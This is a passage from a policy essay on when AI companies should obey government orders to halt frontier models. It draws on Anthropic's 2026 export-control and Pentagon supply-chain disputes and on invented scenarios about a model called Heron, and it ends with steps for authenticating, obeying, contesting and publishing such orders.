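| Stated reasons | Officials explained the danger and the evidence in writing | No |
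| Fit between scope and danger | The order stops the dangerous work and little else | Poor, because it covered people from every foreign country |
| Equal treatment | Similar models face the same standard | Poor, if other models could do the same, as Anthropic found |
| Route to review | An independent body can overturn the order quickly | Weak |

The first two parts matter most at the start. If no law could plausibly cover the work, the instruction is a request, and the company should decide by its own net-harm test. The other four parts mainly affect how soon the company should go to court.

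Anthropic had little to guide it in June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Congress has also exempted export decisions from most of the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court, which would have made a lawsuit harder. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls without telling the company why it had imposed them.

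Anthropic complied, but said that the government should block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Anthropic was still right to obey, because the order was genuine and had an arguable legal basis, and officials might have known of a danger they could not yet describe. If the restriction had lasted six months instead of 18 days, still without written reasons, Anthropic should have asked a court to lift it.

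### Five invented orders

Suppose a parliament bans all training runs above 10²⁶ operations until an agency has approved a safety case. Heron is over the limit, and its makers consider the limit crude. They should stop anyway, because the law applies to every developer, legislators debated it in public, and courts can review the agency's decisions. If the law named only Heron's makers, they should still stop, but they would have stronger grounds to challenge it in court. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, in which a legislature punishes a named party without a trial.

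Suppose the same parliament passes a non-binding resolution urging the company to pause Heron for three months. The members chose to urge rather than command, so the company has no duty to obey. But their vote is good evidence of what the public's representatives want. The company should start no new runs until it has repeated its net-harm test and published its reply to the resolution. It could promise to do both within two weeks.

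A head of state's social media post is harder to judge. At 11 pm, the president posts that Heron must be "shut down NOW" but names no law. Hackers may have taken over the account, but a genuine post can have legal force. In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated part of a post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a final government decision because he had told companies to comply immediately. Heron's makers should call the president's office, pause training for 48 hours, and ask for a written order that names a law. If none arrives, they can treat the post as a request.

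In another case, a foreign government orders the company to stop training Heron. The company has customers in that country but no staff or computers there. The foreign government can forbid sales to its residents, but it has no clear legal power over training elsewhere. Its residents would still be in danger if Heron helped someone start an epidemic, and they have no vote in the country where the company develops Heron. The company should halt sales to them, ask for evidence of the danger, pass the order to its own government, and reconsider the training. If the training run were inside the foreign country, the company should stop it and not restart it abroad to escape the order.

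Finally, the UN Security Council could order every state to stop training runs above an agreed size. This would take nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members. The UN Charter would require member states to carry out the order, but the order would normally apply to companies through national law. Resolution 1540 set a precedent in 2004 by requiring states to pass laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

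This resolution would bring a large benefit by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because it would stop rivals in every country. Its main weakness is that it would not treat states equally, since a permanent member could veto any later attempt to punish its own violations. Heron's makers should start no new runs above the limit once the resolution passes, and stop the current one when national law requires it. They could still go to court. The Security Council had listed Yassin Kadi as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because he had not had a chance to answer the evidence, but kept it in place for up to three months while officials corrected the fault.

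### The Defense Department's blacklist

Not every government demand is an order to halt. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it believed Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence.

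Neither man told Anthropic to stop its research, and Hegseth expected it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. His department had been pressing the company to remove two safeguards. A company's promise to obey orders to stop is no reason for it to obey an order that makes the work more dangerous.

Anthropic did not claim a right to command anyone when it refused to sell its product on certain terms, and it offered to help the department change suppliers. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the department stayed free to hire other contractors even after the California court temporarily blocked the designation in March. Anthropic could point to these facts if the department accused it of Estlund's fallacy on the grounds that elected leaders, not software companies, should decide how the military fights.

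In August the same court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The judge also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract.

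Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the company challenged that designation separately in Washington. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

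The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to the petition, the majority excused missing procedural steps because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is a weak excuse, because the reason to hear the other side is that its answer might change the decision. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

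Two courts examined the same dispute for about six months and reached opposite results under different laws, so Heron's makers can't expect to settle such a question in two hours on a Friday evening.

The Washington ruling could also affect companies that write halting conditions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use this statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A promise to switch off a model that the military already uses might count as such a restriction. A developer could reduce this risk by telling government customers in advance which triggers would affect them and which older model they could use instead.

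### Obeying first and contesting afterwards

The main argument for obeying first is that a company can usually recover from an unnecessary halt, while ignoring a justified order may cause permanent harm. Suppose a regulator issues 100 orders to halt, of which 70 are justified and 30 are mistaken, and a company judges 80% of each kind correctly. If it obeys only the orders it agrees with, it will ignore 14 justified orders and obey 6 mistaken ones. If it obeys every order, it will make 30 errors instead of 20, but all 30 will be unnecessary halts.

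But the errors aren't equally harmful. Suppose an unnecessary halt does 1 unit of harm for each month it lasts, and ignoring a justified order does 20. If every halt lasts a month, obeying all the orders does 30 units of harm, while obeying only those the company judges to be justified does 286. The company would have to judge about 98% of the orders correctly before obeying selectively did less harm than obeying them all.

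The result also depends on how long mistaken halts last. In this example, selective obedience becomes less harmful than obeying first once they last more than about a year. Obeying first therefore requires a quick way to have instructions reviewed, and the example is a poor argument for obeying indefinitely while officials refuse to explain themselves.

A court made a similar comparison in April, when it refused to suspend the Washington designation while it heard the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interfering in military decisions during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company in the same position might go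 out of business before the court decided the case.

#### Pretextual orders

Officials may use safety as a pretext for punishing a critic, and they will be more tempted to if companies always obey. The California judgment shows what evidence can reveal a pretext. The memorandum justifying the designation was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced his decision. Earlier in the week of the announcement, he had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, one of his officials was still negotiating a contract with the company and wrote that they were "very close".

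A company that suspects a pretext should collect evidence of this kind and ask a court for an urgent hearing. It should still stop in the meantime, because an official with a bad motive may also be right about the danger. The company can object publicly while it obeys, and officials will be less inclined to misuse halts if each one leads to a public demand for their evidence.

#### Orders that stop safety work

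The argument for immediate obedience assumes that stopping is safe. If an order covers every use of Heron, including monitoring the company's other agents, switching Heron off at once could cause the harm the government wants to prevent. The company should first shut down those agents or move the monitoring to another model. It should then tell officials in writing which safety jobs it wants to continue and why. If they refuse, it should stop those jobs as soon as it can without putting anyone in immediate danger.

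#### Orders aimed at one firm

An order that stops only the most careful company can backfire in the same way as a lone voluntary halt. But an order that names only one company is not necessarily unfair, because that company may have the first dangerous model. The company should obey, run the same test on its rivals' models if it can, and send officials the results. The government can then extend the order to similar models or explain why the case is different. If it does neither within a few weeks, the company has a good reason to go to court.

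#### Who checks the regulator

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares partly answer Le Pogam's worry about the officials who would hold the kill switch. They point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They also want treaties to stop governments themselves from building superintelligence.

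This is a good answer for a ban that applies to everybody, but it is less convincing for a power to stop one company at a time, because officials can spare their friends. Legislators can limit that power by making each order expire after 30 days unless a judge renews it, and by requiring the regulator to publish how often it has stopped each company.

### What to do when an order arrives

Heron's makers could give their head of safety and chief lawyer joint responsibility for the following steps:

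1. Authenticate the order. The lawyer should call the ministry on a number from the company's own records, because a forger can put a false one in the letter. In June, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent its letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). If nobody answers within an hour, the company should pause the work and keep calling.

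2. Fix the scope. The lawyer should write down which models, activities and people the order covers. Engineers then have to find every route to those models, including alternative model names, automatic fallbacks and internal tools that call them. If the wording is unclear, the company should assume the wider meaning and ask officials to narrow it.

3. Stop the work in the same way as for the company's own halts, and record when each job ended.

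4. Preserve the evidence. This includes the order, the activity logs, an encrypted copy of the model, and dated notes of every conversation with officials. If officials give their evidence only verbally, as Anthropic says they did in June, such notes may be the only record of the reasons.

5. Contest the order if it seems wrong. The company should first ask officials for written reasons and a narrower order, since negotiation may be quicker than a lawsuit. But it must not miss the deadline for going to court, which was 60 days for Anthropic's Washington challenge, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed that challenge five days after it received the notice and asked for an emergency suspension two days later.

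6. Publish whatever the law permits, preferably the whole order. If the details are secret, the company can ask permission to publish the date, the scope and the law that officials relied on. It should also ask whether it may brief a court or legislative committee that can see classified evidence.

7. Restore the work only after an official or court has lifted the order in writing. The head of safety must also check that none of the company's own triggers has fired in the meantime, because the end of a government order does not end the company's own halt.

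### What to promise in advance

A company that promises to obey "legitimate instructions" without defining them can reject any order it dislikes. Heron's makers could instead publish these commitments:

- They will obey a genuine written order to stop from their national legislature, a court or a responsible agency within a day, unless no law could plausibly cover the work.
- If they have received no written reasons within 30 days, they will ask a court to suspend the order, and will keep obeying until it rules.
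- They will not move the halted work to another country, company or contractor.
- The promise does not cover orders to continue dangerous work, remove a safeguard or hand over a model.

The last commitment only prevents officials from treating the company's promise to stop research as a promise to do anything they ask. Other laws still apply to the company.

Making such a list means deciding whose authority to accept. William Saunders, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposed in 2024 that people making high-risk decisions about AI seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. He had been troubled that OpenAI's chief executive had the final say on whether a model was safe enough to release.

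Readers of Saunders's essay raised doubts. One cited an older argument that an organisation answering to a very large audience will follow the lowest common denominator of that audience's values. If it tries to answer to "the public", it may end up communicating only through its press office. On this view, it is better to answer to a few trusted people who watch closely and are themselves watched by a wider audience. Another reader would have emphasised informing the public more than seeking its authority. Saunders conceded that he had under-defined the principle and had become less optimistic about it, but he still thought companies should try to answer to a wider group of people.

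These doubts are reasons not to ask the whole public to judge each training run, but they aren't reasons to stop a legislature or agency from halting one. A few well-informed people can examine Heron closely while a body with broader authority keeps the power to halt it. Saunders's principle applies most strongly to a decision to continue, because stopping usually puts strangers in less danger and so needs less authority.

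### When two governments disagree

When two governments' instructions appear to conflict, Heron's makers can usually obey both. If one government orders them to stop and another permits them to continue, they can stop without disobeying either. If both order a halt but set different conditions for restarting, the makers can usually meet both sets.

A real conflict arises when one government forbids what another requires. For example, EU law forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions, although a company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm it. In AI, one government might order a halt while another uses a law like the Defense Production Act to demand continued service.

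If one government orders a halt and another orders the company to keep supplying a model, the company should first look for a way to satisfy both, such as stopping the new model and supplying an older one. If there is none, the country where the staff and computers are normally has the stronger legal claim, and the company should ask the other government, or a court there, to excuse it. If both governments have a strong claim, the company should generally choose the halt, because it can restart a paused run later. But if people need the service to stay safe, as when a model helps run a hospital, the company should keep it going until they can switch to something else.

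One government may also demand a copy of Heron's weights while another forbids the company to export them. The company should leave the encrypted copy where it is and ask the two governments to agree on who may inspect it, because no court can be sure of getting every copy back once the weights have left the country.
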